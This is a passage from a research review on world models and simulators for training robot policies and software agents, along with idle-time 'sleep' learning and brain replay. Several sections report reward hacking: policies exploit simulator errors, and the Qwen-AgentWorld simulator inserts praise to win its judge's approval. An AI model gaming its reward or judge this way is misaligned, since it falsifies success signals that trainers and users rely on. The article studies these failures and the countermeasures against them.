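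The tests did not show that better prediction improves control either. Across four LIBERO suites, Cosmos Policy completed 96.6% of tasks after the repair and 96.8% after the same amount of ordinary training. In RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, one version of the repair made the model's predicted values respond more strongly to changed actions, but its success at opening a drawer fell from 28 to 17 out of 30 attempts. Choosing the best of several candidate actions by their predicted values had no statistically clear benefit. It remains unknown whether a policy would learn more from imagined training inside a repaired model.

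One result seems to conflict with WoVR's. Training on altered demonstrations produced a gap of 0.124 between the average values of successful and failing actions, while training on fresh failures by the policy itself produced a gap of only 0.014. Both used 140 failures and the same successful replays. However, the test failures came from the same six kinds of alteration as the training failures, which favours the altered demonstrations. WoVR used 1,000 new attempts, including successes, and measured how well the policy performed afterwards. Altered demonstrations may well be better for teaching a model that actions matter, while a policy's own attempts show which mistakes it currently makes. *WorldGuide* (2026) combines related ideas by training first on a collection with many failures and then on matched pairs of successes and failures.

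### Two ways to feed real failures back

World-VLA-Loop and VLAW both train the video model on real failures, but they differ in how the policy then learns. World-VLA-Loop looks for near misses, such as a gripper that closes just beside the cup, because video models most easily mistake these failures for successes. For each new task, it collects about 50 successes and 50 failures. It also builds the reward model into the video generator, so one network learns to produce the frames and to predict success. Both choices made the videos more accurate. On one LIBERO task, the generated outcome matched the real one in 92% of cases, compared with 60% without near misses and 68% without the reward predictor.

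In the first round of training on a physical robot, the policy still clearly exploited an error in the video model. The robot had to push a cube into a dustpan, but the policy learned to move in front of the cube because the video model mispredicted the effect of this movement. Liu and colleagues recorded the policy's real attempts, added them to the data and retrained the video model. They then trained the policy again from its original version, rather than continuing from the first round's policy.

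| Task | Original policy | After the first round | After the second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the cup on the plate | 13.3% | 36.7% | 50.0% |
| Push the cube into the dustpan | 26.7% | 40.0% | 53.3% |

Restarting the policy makes this a fairly clean test of the refreshed world model, but each second-round gain is only four more successes in 30 trials.

*VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses failed attempts to train the video model but not the policy. In each of two rounds, a real robot made 50 attempts at each of five kinds of task, including wiping a whiteboard and scooping peanuts. The video model learned from all of them and then generated 500 imagined attempts per task. A reward model picked out the apparent successes, and the policy learned to imitate these and the real successes.

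Training the video model on the robot's own real attempts removed most of its bias toward predicting success. When the model had seen only expert demonstrations of the tasks, it depicted 11 of 20 real failures as successes. After training on the robot's attempts, it made this error only once, but it depicted four of 30 real successes as failures, up from two.

VLAW raised the average success rate by 39.2 percentage points over the original policy. Imitating only the successes from the same number of real attempts, which requires no world model, accounts for about 27.6 of these points, or more than two thirds. The imagined attempts added the other 11.6.

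Imitation also limits how far a policy can drift. Guo and colleagues show that their update approximates reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from the earlier policy. WMPO leaves out such a penalty so that the policy can discover new behaviour, but this also makes it freer to find errors in the video model. VLAW's policy can still copy a false success, but it can't learn from failed attempts which actions to avoid, so the threshold for counting an attempt as a success is important. Guo and colleagues accept an imagined attempt only when the reward model assigns a high enough probability to success, and they can raise that threshold when too many false successes get through.

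## Language models as training environments for software agents

A software agent deals mostly with text. It sends a command, a search query or a request to a tool, and text comes back. A language model can generate that text, so it can stand in for the real system during training. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls a model used this way a text world model. The simulated text may be a web page, terminal output, a tool's response or a user's reply.

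The simulator's prompt describes the system and its tools, sometimes gives a starting state, and lists everything that has happened so far. The training program adds the agent's latest action, and the model generates what the real system would return. If the agent runs a script that needs too much memory, the simulator has to predict the failure and produce the right error message. A web page can be thousands of tokens long, but a click changes only a few elements, so some simulators predict only the change.

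Real websites load slowly and limit how many requests an agent can send, and some actions, such as purchases, can't be undone. A simulator avoids these problems but, like a video model, leaves a gap between simulation and reality. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, trace such gaps to differences in observations, actions, transitions and rewards. In one of their examples, GPT-5's error rate in calling tools was 13.5% for English requests and 28.5% for Chinese ones. Models often copied words from the user's language into fields where the software expected English. A simulator that accepts such calls would not teach an agent to translate those words.

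### An order that had already shipped

Suppose an agent works for an online shop, and a customer wants to cancel an order and get a refund. The agent has tools to look up an order, cancel it or open a return. The simulator's prompt includes a long shipping log, and one line records that a courier collected the parcel in the morning.

The agent calls the cancellation tool straight away. The real shop's code would check the database, find the status "shipped", and return an error with an instruction to open a return instead. The simulator has no database, so if most cancellations in its training data succeeded, it may well generate the usual confirmation, including a refund. When the agent looks up the order to check, the simulator reports it as cancelled because the false confirmation is now part of the history. The transcript is consistent, so a second language model, acting as judge, assigns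 a reward of 1. In the real shop, the parcel would still arrive and the customer would get no refund.

Suppose the training program runs eight attempts at this task and uses GRPO, which compares each attempt with the rest of its group. The agent cancels directly in five attempts, notices the log and opens a return in two, and gives up in one.

| Attempts | Real reward | Advantage from real rewards | Simulated reward | Advantage from simulated rewards |
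|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel directly (5) | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | 0.38 |
| Open a return (2) | 1 | 1.73 | 1 | 0.38 |
| Give up (1) | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −2.65 |

The simulated rewards reinforce the useless cancellation as much as the correct return, as with the robots' false successes. If all eight attempts had cancelled directly, the error would not have affected the update, because their rewards would have been equal in both the simulator and the real shop, and a group with equal rewards gives no learning signal.

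### Right replies, wrong records

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measures how well language models keep track of a system's stored data. Its 400 tests come from 167 small software environments, such as a system for managing mutual funds. In each test, the model gets the complete stored data, a tool call and the tool's code. It has to predict the tool's reply and list every change to the data, and the researchers compare both with the result of running the code. This should be easier than ordinary simulation, where the model has to infer the stored data from the history.

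The table gives the percentage of exactly correct predictions, first as a range across seven large models and then for GPT-5.4.

| Changes to the stored data | Tests | Data correct, seven models | Data correct, GPT-5.4 | Reply correct, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 99–100 | 100 | 71 |
| 1 to 2 | 50 | 22–50 | 40 | 80 |
| 3 to 6 | 200 | 8.5–17.5 | 17.5 | 75 |
| 7 to 12 | 50 | 4–28 | 26 | 74 |

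All seven models are nearly perfect when a call fails or only looks something up. Accuracy drops steeply as the number of changes grows, and no model gets more than 4% of the tests right with exactly five changes. Many models predict that nothing changes. Some do a little better in the bottom row, because the large updates they get right mostly repeat one change across many records.

The models predict replies much more accurately than data, which is a problem for training. In tests with at least three changes where the predicted data were wrong, four of the models still produced the exact reply 50% to 64% of the time. In those cases an agent would see no sign of the error, as in the shop example.

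The percentages probably overstate the harm, though. A single wrong field counts as a failure, and some fields hold clock times that no model could work out from its input. The models also ran with their step-by-step reasoning switched off. With specialised training, a model with only 4 billion parameters reached 45.3% overall, three points above the best large model, but it too scored close to zero when there were five or more changes.

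Other researchers test whole rollouts by replaying the agent's simulated actions in the real environment. *From Word to World* (2025) reports consistency of 91% to 96% in three well-structured text worlds. Rollouts drifted more in open-ended environments, where consistency was 56% in one test. It rose to nearly 100% when the rollout started from real search results, much as starting from a real first frame reduced drift in WoVR's videos. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) argues that a simulator's text can differ from the real text as long as the agent would choose the same action after reading either. By that standard, a wrong timestamp is usually harmless, but leaving out the word "shipped" can change what the agent does next.

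### Simulated training that keeps up with real training

Despite these errors, agents trained in simulators sometimes do as well as agents trained on the real system. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) describes Simia, in which OpenAI's o4-mini acts as both the environment and the judge. The model's prompt contains the tool specifications, the reply format, one sample transcript and the history. The agent, a 7-billion-parameter model, first learned to imitate simulated transcripts. It then practised on OfficeBench tasks that need one application, such as a calendar or a spreadsheet, and was tested on tasks that need two or three.

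| Training | Two applications (%) | Three applications (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 57.8 | 27.3 |
| Followed by practice in the real environment | 60.8 | 28.6 |
| Followed by practice in the simulator | 64.7 | 34.5 |

Li and colleagues suggest that the simulator's error messages explain the difference. The real environment returns a short, fixed message when an action fails. The simulator might explain that a meeting overlaps with the lunch break, which lets the agent fix the mistake and earn the reward. So o4-mini was giving the agent hints as well as simulating the environment. That may be a good way to train an agent, but it doesn't show that simulated feedback is better than equally helpful real feedback. The simulator-trained agent's lead is also small. Most of the published scores are consistent with a test of 51 two-application tasks and 55 three-application tasks. If those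 were the totals, the agent solved about two more two-application tasks and three more three-application tasks.

*Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces DreamGym, which adds two things to the basic simulator. Before predicting a response, DreamGym retrieves similar past interactions from a replay buffer. It also generates new tasks by varying those on which the agent's results are most mixed. It scores each task as $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of attempts in which the agent succeeds. With eight attempts, four successes give a score of 0.25, one success gives about 0.11, and eight successes or none give 0.

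The tests covered an online shop (WebShop), household tasks described in text (ALFWorld) and a set of realistic websites (WebArena). The table shows success rates averaged across three agents trained with GRPO.

| Training | Real steps | WebShop (%) | ALFWorld (%) | WebArena (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real environment | 80,000 | 64.4 | 72.0 | 6.5 |
| DreamGym | 0 | 63.8 | 66.5 | 11.7 |
| DreamGym, then the real environment | 5,000 | 72.5 | 74.4 | 11.6 |

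The zero counts only real steps taken while the agent trains. The simulator learned from recordings of real interactions, so it still depends on real data. Agents trained only in simulation roughly matched those trained in the real environment on WebShop but did worse on ALFWorld. Their results compared most favorably with real training on WebArena, which is hard to reset and so poorly suited to real reinforcement learning. The paper's text puts DreamGym's success rate there above 30%, but its table has no DreamGym result above 14.5%. In the most useful result, shown in the bottom row, agents that practiced briefly in the real environment after simulated training did better on all three benchmarks than agents given sixteen times as much real practice and no simulated training.

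### False successes multiply during training

*Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?* (Mao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of training more directly, also on WebShop. An attempt succeeds only if the agent buys an item that meets every requirement. After 150 updates, the agent trained in the real shop succeeded on 63.5% of 200 test tasks, and the one trained in the simulator on 56.5%. The best mixture of the two reached 68.5%. It began with 30 updates in the real shop, then ran a random half of the tasks there and the other half in the simulator. Each score has a standard error of about 3.4 points, and the best mixture had scored 52.5% just 30 updates earlier, so the order of the mixtures could easily change in a repeat.

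The evidence that agents exploit the simulator's errors is stronger. Mao and colleagues took agents from different stages of simulator training, recorded 1,024 simulated attempts by each, and replayed the actions in the real shop. False successes, which are purchases that succeeded only in the simulator, rose from 37 after 30 updates to 131 after 75. False failures stayed between 8 and 12, so almost all of the increase in errors favoured the agent.

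In one set of runs, correcting the false successes in half of each update's groups raised the final success rate from 45.0% to 60.5%, while correcting the false failures raised it to 52.5%. Correcting both raised it to only 55.0%, less than correcting the false successes alone, which is odd and again suggests that the results are quite noisy.

Checking every attempt in the real shop would cancel the savings, so a small classifier estimated which groups' advantages a check would change most. When training started from an agent already trained in the simulator, using the classifier to choose a quarter of the groups to check led to 61.0% success, compared with 53.5% for random checks.

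DreamGym's task generator may explain why its agents kept up with real training on WebShop when Mao and colleagues' agents did not. The generator seems to have made up for a worse environment by choosing better practice tasks. Without it, DreamGym's score fell from 63.9% to 57.3%, which is 7.7 points below the 65.0% that real training of what appears to be the same agent reached. Mao and colleagues found a similar gap of 7 points.

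### How Qwen-AgentWorld learned to simulate

The most ambitious simulator of this kind comes from Alibaba's Qwen team. In June 2026, Zuo, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, presented two models, with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters, that simulate seven kinds of environment: tool servers, web search, terminals, software projects, Android phones, websites and desktop computers. They drew on more than 10 million recorded interactions and trained the models in three stages:

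1. In continued pre-training, the model learns to predict the recorded responses, along with specialist texts on subjects such as law and medicine. The program largely ignores responses that merely echo the agent's request, because they contain almost no information about the environment.
2. In supervised fine-tuning, 7,094 selected examples teach the model to reason about what an action will do before it generates the response.
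3. In reinforcement learning, the model predicts one response at a time. A language model scores each prediction for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality. Where a program can check the answer, that check also counts, and the two signals have a weight of nine to one.

In the third stage, the simulator is itself a policy trained to maximize a reward, and it learned to exploit its judge. It inserted praise into the simulated responses, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", and repeated key terms from the judge's instructions. Both raised its score without making the simulation more accurate.

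Zuo and colleagues countered this in three ways. Part of the reward comes from the program's checks, which flattery can't affect. The judge's instructions now separate content that has to match exactly, such as a file's contents, from details that only have to be plausible, such as a process number, so praise in an exact-match section earns nothing. A strict filter also removes the simulator's reasoning, so the judge receives only the predicted response.

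This kind of cheating could harm both the simulator's training and the agent's. A sentence that raises the judge's score during the simulator's training looks to an agent like confirmation that its action worked. If the simulator kept writing such sentences after training, it would produce the false successes that Mao and colleagues found most harmful.

The larger model scored 58.7 out of 100 on the team's own benchmark, which compares predictions with real responses. That was up from 54.7 before the three stages, and GPT-5.4 scored 58.3. The larger model was by far weakest at search, where it scored 37.8.

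### What the control instructions changed

Zuo and colleagues then used the larger model to train agents. In one experiment, an agent with 35 billion parameters practised using tools that connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to software. They tested the agent on real tools with two benchmarks of multi-step tasks.

| Agent | Tool Decathlon (%) | MCPMark (%) |
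|---|---|---|
| Before simulated training | 32.4 | 21.5 |
| After training without control instructions | 31.5 | 24.6 |
| After training with control instructions | 36.1 | 33.8 |

The drop from 32.4 to 31.5 on Tool Decathlon is tiny. The scores fit a test of 108 tasks, so the drop would be one task and the gain with control instructions would be four. The MCPMark result is much stronger, with a gain of 12.3 points, or about 16 of 127 tasks. The agent improved most on databases and on the note-taking service Notion. It did not improve on GitHub, and it still failed every browser-automation task.

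Some of the control instructions make the task harder, for example by adding errors or withholding part of a result. The controlled prompts also give the simulator information about the system's hidden state, such as database contents, user permissions and what the final state should be. Zuo and colleagues derived all this from real tool sessions that had passed automatic checks. In the shop example, the simulator would get a note that the order had shipped. They blame the failure of uncontrolled simulation on a lack of such grounding, and EnvSimBench makes that plausible. However, no experiment separates the effect of the extra information from that of the extra difficulty, so it's unclear how much each contributed.

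The quality of the simulator also matters. In another experiment, agents practised in 4,000 simulated environments modelled on OpenClaw, a platform for everyday digital work such as scheduling and email. Training with Qwen-AgentWorld as the simulator raised the score on one OpenClaw benchmark from 47.9 to 55.0. Training with Qwen3.6-Plus, a general model from the same family, left the score almost unchanged at 47.8.

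### Learning to search a fictional web

For web search, the researchers created 1,000 fictional worlds, each with a database of 300 to 500 rows of invented facts. One world covers the smartphone market in 2029, with real brands and made-up phone models. A program computes the correct answer to each question from the database, and Qwen-AgentWorld generates search results and web pages that fit the invented facts.

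This has two advantages over simulating a real search engine. The agent can't answer from memory, so it has to search. It also can't learn false information about the real world, because it never sees invented claims presented as real facts.

The test was WideSearch, a set of 200 tasks in which an agent fills in a table with information from the real web. The score measures how many cells the agent gets right, with penalties for wrong and missing entries. Training in fictional worlds raised the score of the 35-billion-parameter agent from 34.0 to 50.3 and that of a 397-billion-parameter agent from 70.1 to 74.0. The smaller agent's gain was the largest on any of these tests, and it came in the area where the simulator is least accurate. That makes sense if the agent was learning how to search, which it can practise on invented facts as long as the fictional world is consistent.

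### Was it the simulation or the exercise?

Zuo and colleagues also trained the smaller agent with a live search engine. Over the first 60 training steps, this version reached 45.6, compared with 50.3 for the version trained in simulation. They conclude that controlled simulation can surpass real training.

The two agents trained under different conditions, however. The simulator had instructions to write search snippets that "tease information without fully answering", so its agent had to open pages to find the facts, whereas real snippets often contained enough to answer. As a result, the simulator-trained agent went from opening 2.5 pages per task to opening 4.0, while the agent trained on live search dropped to 1.5. WideSearch requires complete tables of details, which favors an agent that reads the pages.

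The practice questions must have differed too, since nobody can find the invented facts on the live web. The comparison therefore changes the environment, the questions and the design of the snippets at once. Two further runs would help separate their effects. In one, the simulator would return ordinary snippets. In the other, a program could easily shorten the live engine's snippets before the agent sees them. If that agent also learned to open pages and caught up, most of the advantage would come from the design of the exercise, not from the simulation.

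The result is still useful, because the main reason Zuo and colleagues give for using a simulator is that they can redesign the exercise, and a live search engine offers much less room for that. But the 4.7-point lead is evidence for well-designed practice, and it doesn't show that a simulated search engine is better for training than a real one under the same conditions.

### Giving the simulator a database

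The most direct way to keep a simulator from losing track of its records is to store them outside the language model. *Agent World Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write the environment as software, which then runs without the model. The model first invents a scenario, such as an online shop, and ten tasks that users might want done. It then designs a database for those tasks, fills it with sample records, and writes the tools in Python. If some code fails to run, the model receives the error message and tries to correct the code, up to five times.

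In such an environment, the cancellation tool would look up the order, find "shipped" and return an error, if the generated code includes that rule. The database would also stay the same for the rest of the attempt, regardless of what the agent had written or the tools had returned. Wang and colleagues produced 1,000 environments with 35,062 tools, for about 57 dollars per hundred environments. They report that agents trained only in these environments also do better in unfamiliar ones.

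Rewards are harder to repair. For every task, the language model also writes a program that compares the database before and after the attempt. In the shop, the comparison would show that no refund had gone through. But generated environments have bugs, and a rigid check may reject a good solution or accept a bad one, so a language model makes the final decision after reading both the comparison and the transcript. Mao and colleagues found that in tool environments from this project, a code-based check and a language-model judge disagreed on 1,147 of 1,152 attempts. The disagreement would hardly have affected GRPO, because in 139 of the 144 groups each method gave every attempt in the group the same reward.

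Code also works only where somebody can write down the rules, which is possible for a shop or a calendar but not for a search engine over the whole web. *Agent-World* (2026) tries to keep generated environments closer to reality by basing them on descriptions of real MCP servers. The fictional search worlds are a compromise in which a database holds the facts and a language model writes the pages around them.

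### Training on what really happened next

The other repair is to compare the model's predictions with real responses and reward it for getting close. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) calls its version RWML. The agent first acts in the real environment, and the program records what followed each action. The model then predicts each next state $\hat s$, and the program compares the prediction with the real one, $s$:

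$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } 1 - \cos\big(E(\hat s),\,E(s)\big) < \tau, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

$E$ is an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The left side of the inequality is small when the two texts are similar, and $\tau$ is the threshold. The model can word its prediction differently from the real response and still earn the reward.

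RWML trains the agent itself to predict its environment, while the other methods here train a separate simulator. An agent that can predict what a tool will return should choose its calls better. On ALFWorld, RWML raised the success rate from 13.0% to 32.6% without any reward for completing tasks. Ordinary reinforcement learning on task success reached 81.0%, and RWML followed by the same reinforcement learning reached 87.9%. On τ²-Bench, where agents handle customer service requests, reinforcement learning alone reached 38.0% and the combination reached 43.7%. The agent barely improved in a control experiment that rewarded only correct formatting, so the gains came from predicting the environment.

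The choice of reward strongly affected results. When a language-model judge giving scores between 0 and 1 replaced the embedding comparison, success on ALFWorld fell to 3.6%, below the untrained agent's rate. The judge sometimes rewarded responses that exploited it, a problem also seen in Qwen-AgentWorld's self-praise. With a judge restricted to scores of 0 or 1, success was higher, at 14.5%. Embedding comparisons can also mislead, because they may treat "the order was cancelled" and "the order was not cancelled" as similar, although the difference decides whether the customer gets a refund.

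RWML's results suggest that an agent can benefit from a world model without practising inside one, though they don't show that the same training would produce a better simulator for other agents. Zuo and colleagues also found this benefit when they trained the 35-billion-parameter agent only to predict environments' responses. Its WideSearch score rose from 33.4 to 46.2, although it ran no searches during this training. The agent trained on live search scored about the same, 45.6, so matching that score seems a fairly weak test of simulated training.

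## Learning during idle periods

A language-model assistant may work two hours a day and sit idle the other 22. Several groups now use the idle time to improve the agent, and many of them call this sleep or dreaming. Suppose an assistant has spent the day on a company's expense claims. Overnight it could add to its notes that claims above 500 euros go to the finance director. It could also prepare answers to questions it might get in the morning, such as each department's total for the month. Or a training program could update its weights so that it attaches receipts without a reminder. Only the weight update is training in the strict sense, because notes and prepared answers affect the assistant's behavior only by changing the text it reads.

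The difference matters most when something goes wrong. A wrong total does harm until the figures change or are no longer needed. A wrong note can mislead the assistant for months, but anyone who finds it can delete it. A bad habit in the weights is harder to remove because it isn't stored as a separate entry, and it may also affect tasks unrelated to expenses. The surest remedy is to restore an older copy of the weights, which also discards everything useful the assistant has learned since.

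### Preparing answers before the question

Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Sleep-time Compute*, studied prepared answers at the company Letta and the University of California, Berkeley. A model usually receives background material $c$, such as a document or a codebase, together with a question $q$, and does all its reasoning while the user waits. In their method the model first gets the background alone and rewrites it with inferences that might be useful later:

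$$S(c) \to c', \qquad T_b(q, c') \to a .$$

$S$ is the idle-time step, $c'$ is the enriched background, and $T_b$ is the reasoning that produces the answer $a$ once the question arrives. This reasoning can use a much smaller computation budget $b$ than before.

In one test problem, Alice and Bob take turns removing one or four tokens from a stack. Alice goes first, and whoever takes the last token wins. While idle, a model could work out that Bob can force a win exactly when the number of tokens leaves a remainder of 0 or 2 when divided by 5. If the model is then asked how many stack sizes from 1 to 2,024 let Bob force a win, it only has to count them (the answer is 809).

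Lin and colleagues tested the method by splitting existing maths problems into background and question. On school-level problems and on 60 problems from AIME, an American maths competition, models needed about a fifth as much computation after the question arrived to reach the same accuracy. More computation during the idle period raised accuracy by up to 13% on the school problems and 18% on AIME. Because much of the computation is moved to the idle period, the method saves the most when several questions share a background. With ten questions per background, the average cost per question fell by a factor of 2.5, assuming that computation costs ten times as much while a user waits.

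Preparing in advance also helped more when the question was more predictable. The researchers measured predictability by having another language model read the background and calculating the probability it gave to the actual question. However, the predictable questions were also far simpler, so difficulty may explain part of the trend.

When the model had a large computation budget after seeing the question, the ordinary method did slightly better on the school problems, and it could also do better in a test on software projects. Lin and colleagues suspect that irrelevant preparation distracts the model. Preparation can also be wrong. At the lowest budget, the model was instructed not to recompute anything it had prepared, so a mistake could carry over into the answer.

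### Rewriting the notes

In May 2026, Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* announced a feature called dreaming, which reviews an agent's past sessions and reorganises its memory. According to Anthropic's *Dreams* documentation, the reorganised memory goes into a separate store and the original stays unchanged. Developers can review the new version and discard it, or let the system update memory automatically.

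Review is worthwhile because rewriting can ruin good notes. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the correct solutions to 19 abstract puzzles it had already solved without notes, and had it update a set of written lessons after each puzzle. By the tenth round, it solved about 53% of the same puzzles. When it wrote the lessons from all the solutions in one pass, it still solved every puzzle. Choosing puzzles the model had already solved makes the drop look larger, but average accuracy also fell on a broader set of 33 puzzles, from 58.5% without notes to 38.5% after ten rounds. Agents that could keep the raw records of their work did much better than agents forced to summarise them.

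*Can an LLM dream?* (Zou, 2026) tests what happens when the day's record contains errors. The experiment was based on neuroscientist Erik Hoel's theory that dreams distort the day's events so that the brain does not learn them too literally. Claude Opus 5.5 went through ten simulated days of conversation and rewrote its memory each night, while its weights stayed fixed. Before each rewrite, Zou corrupted up to 40% of the messages with either plausible but wrong details or text from *Moby-Dick*.

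After ten nights, wrong details at the highest rate had lowered the share of questions the agent answered correctly from 76% to 60%. Random text had no consistent effect, since the model recognised it and left it out. When one message held the right detail and another a plausible wrong one, the agent answered only 40% of the questions correctly, compared with 75% without corruption. Neither kind of distortion helped the agent apply what it had learned to new tasks. A model that rewrites notes can reject obvious nonsense, but a program that updates weights on every example can't do so unless someone builds a filter for it.

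Deleting a wrong note may not be enough either. *MemDoctor* (2026) inserted errors into an agent's memory and found that 80% of the distorted facts were still there at the end of the dialogue. These errors did far more damage when no other record supported the right answer. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how a bad rule can also return after it is deleted. The rule shapes what the agent does, the agent stores a record of that behaviour, and it later derives the same rule from the record.

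### Overnight training on the day's work

Liu, He and colleagues at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and StepFun use idle time to train agents in imagination. In their method, Sleep-Time Evolving, the agent records its interactions with a user during the day. At night, a program turns these records into a model of the user's world and uses the model to generate practice tasks with checkable results. The agent then trains on these tasks with reinforcement learning. For the expense assistant, a task might be an invented claim with a missing receipt, plus a check that the assistant asks for the receipt before forwarding the claim.

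Liu and colleagues report that agents completed more tasks the next day, worked more efficiently and improved on related tasks. The users were simulated, so these results can't show whether an agent would learn a real person's habits correctly. If the program treated a one-off request as a standing preference, the practice tasks would reward the agent all night for following a preference the user didn't have.

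*Sleep-Time Training* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026), by the same lead researchers, gives detailed scores for a method that avoids imagined tool responses. A second model, GPT-5.6-Luna, corrects the day's attempts, and the program runs the corrected actions in the test environment to get genuine responses. The agent first learns to imitate the corrected attempts that pass a check. It then makes new attempts, and GPT-5.6-Luna replaces the earliest faulty step in each. The agent continues from there on its own, and GRPO compares the original attempts with the repaired ones.

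The benchmark has 100 tasks spread over four days, for one invented user with fixed preferences. A score out of 100 combines completing the task, avoiding unnecessary steps and following the user's preferences. The table compares the method with the best of three other methods, two of which only store notes. "Unseen" tasks were kept out of training.

| Agent | Best rival, all tasks | Sleep-Time Training, all tasks | Best rival, unseen tasks | Sleep-Time Training, unseen tasks |
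|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 21.8 | 40.8 | 18.2 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 31.6 | 41.0 | 27.9 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14.0 | 21.0 | 13.6 | 18.8 |

A night's training took about 1.5 to 2.6 hours on eight processors, so it would fit into a normal night. The gains are large, but some probably come from copying a stronger model. The two smaller agents perform almost equally well after training, although the 9B agent does much better than the 4B one under every competing method.

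The evidence that the agent learned the user's preferences is weaker. Removing every hint about them from the prompt lowered the 4B agent's score only from 40.8 to 39.3. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the preferences are now stored in the agent's weights. But one note-taking rival's score rose from 20.9 to 23.5 in the same comparison, so the hints apparently made little difference to the score in the first place.

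The method also depends on resetting the environment and trying again. This is easy with the benchmark's mock services, but a real assistant can't resend yesterday's emails to find out whether better ones would have got replies. For such tasks, the assistant would need a safe copy of the system or a simulated one, and a language-model simulator can wrongly report success.

### Rehearsing old tasks in a world model

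Repeated weight updates can also cause catastrophic forgetting, in which learning a new task destroys older skills. Tharwat, Nematollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Dream to Remember*, use a world model to prevent this in robots. Their robot policy turns random noise into movements, so different noise produces different movements. They freeze the policy and train a small network, called a steering module, to choose the noise. The module minimises

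$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\mathrm{RL}} + \alpha\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{BC}} + \lambda\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{KL}} .$$

The first term improves performance on the new task. The second keeps movements close to those of the original policy, and applies only when the new task is learned in imagination. For the rehearsal, the world model generates rollouts of old tasks from a few stored images, and the third term penalizes the module for choosing different noise in them than it did before.

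On CALVIN, a simulated table with a drawer, a slider and lights, the module improved at eight tasks, one after another and entirely in imagination. Average success rose from 63.7% to 74.8%, but without rehearsal it ended at 63.6%. Fine-tuning the policy with a small set of added weights lowered average success to 11.7%.

The second test used tasks from LIBERO-90 that neither the policy nor the world model had seen. To check whether the world model was good enough to train in, Tharwat and colleagues had some policies imitate real demonstrations and others imitate the world model's version of the same demonstrations. The first group succeeded in 74.9% of attempts and the second in 19.6%. They concluded that a policy optimised in this model would exploit its errors, so they trained each new task in the LIBERO simulator instead. The imitation test did not measure exploitation directly, but the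 gap was large enough to make their inference sensible.

The same world model was still good enough for rehearsal. After eight new tasks, average success on them had risen from 10.4% to 74.9% with rehearsal in the world model, compared with 16.9% without rehearsal. Rehearsing on stored frames from simulator attempts gave 73.9% but used about 59,000 frames, while rehearsing in the world model used only about 400 stored images.

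Rehearsal can work with a poor model because it doesn't maximise an imagined reward. It penalises the module for behaving differently than it did before, whatever the imagined scene looks like. An inaccurate scene may waste an update or preserve behaviour in the wrong situation, but it can't make a bad new behaviour look successful.

On a physical Franka arm, the module learned three tasks in imagination, and its average success rate ended 30 percentage points above the original policy's, compared with 15 points without rehearsal. With 20 attempts per task, the gap between the two gains is nine successes in 60 attempts.

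### What replay does in the brain

Brains also process experience offline. When a rat runs through a maze, cells in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, fire at particular places. The same patterns recur while the animal rests, which is called replay. Replay often coincides with sharp-wave ripples, short bursts of fast electrical activity. According to *Memory engram stability and flexibility*, disrupting ripples or inhibiting replay impairs memory storage, and lengthening ripples improves memory. *Sleep EEG oscillations and synaptic plasticity in memory consolidation* describes recordings from inside the human brain that also show compressed replay during sleep.

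Replay therefore plays some part in memory, but *Drift-diffusion dynamics of hippocampal replay* notes that its exact functions are still unresolved. Even detecting it reliably is difficult. Replay can also occur without ripples, as Widloski and Foster (2025) found in rats in *Replay without sharp wave ripples in a spatial memory task*, so an experiment that disrupts ripples may leave some replay intact.

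Some of this activity looks more like imagination than a replay of past experience. *Human hippocampal ripples tune cortical responses based on predicted uncertainty* cites work on rodents in which cells fired in sequences that matched available paths the animals had never taken. This is the closest known biological parallel to an imagined rollout, but it does not show that the brain assigns rewards to such paths and learns from them as an agent does.

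*Modelling the Control of Offline Processing with Reinforcement Learning* (Spens, Burgess and Behrens, NeurIPS 2025) presents a computer model that alternates between wake and sleep. In each sleep phase, a controller chooses three actions. It can train a learner on stored memories, update a world model from them, or train the learner on data that the world model generates. The controller's reward is the learner's performance in the next wake phase.

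Whether stored or generated experience worked better depended on what the learner had recently seen. In a task of recognising ten kinds of clothing, stored images worked better when each wake phase included all ten kinds (41% accuracy, against 36% with generated images). When each wake phase showed only two kinds, the learner forgot the others, and generated images worked better (31% against 17%). In a small maze that kept changing, the controller learned to update the world model and then practise in it. The learner reached its goal in 82% of attempts, compared with 16% when it trained only on stored paths. These are toy problems, and Spens and colleagues present the work as a basis for predictions about the brain. The results still support the view that generated experience is useful when real experience is scarce or unbalanced, but can be worse than real data otherwise.

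### How far the comparison with sleep goes

The comparison with sleep holds best for methods that collect experience in one phase and learn from it in another, especially if they mix old material with new to prevent forgetting. *Dream to Remember* mixes the two but doesn't require the robot to be idle. In *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026), a language model first transfers recent knowledge into newly activated weights, then trains on data it has generated itself. The paper takes the comparison further by likening the first phase to deep sleep and the second to REM sleep, which is associated with dreams. Its experiments support the algorithm, but they don't show that the brain works the same way.

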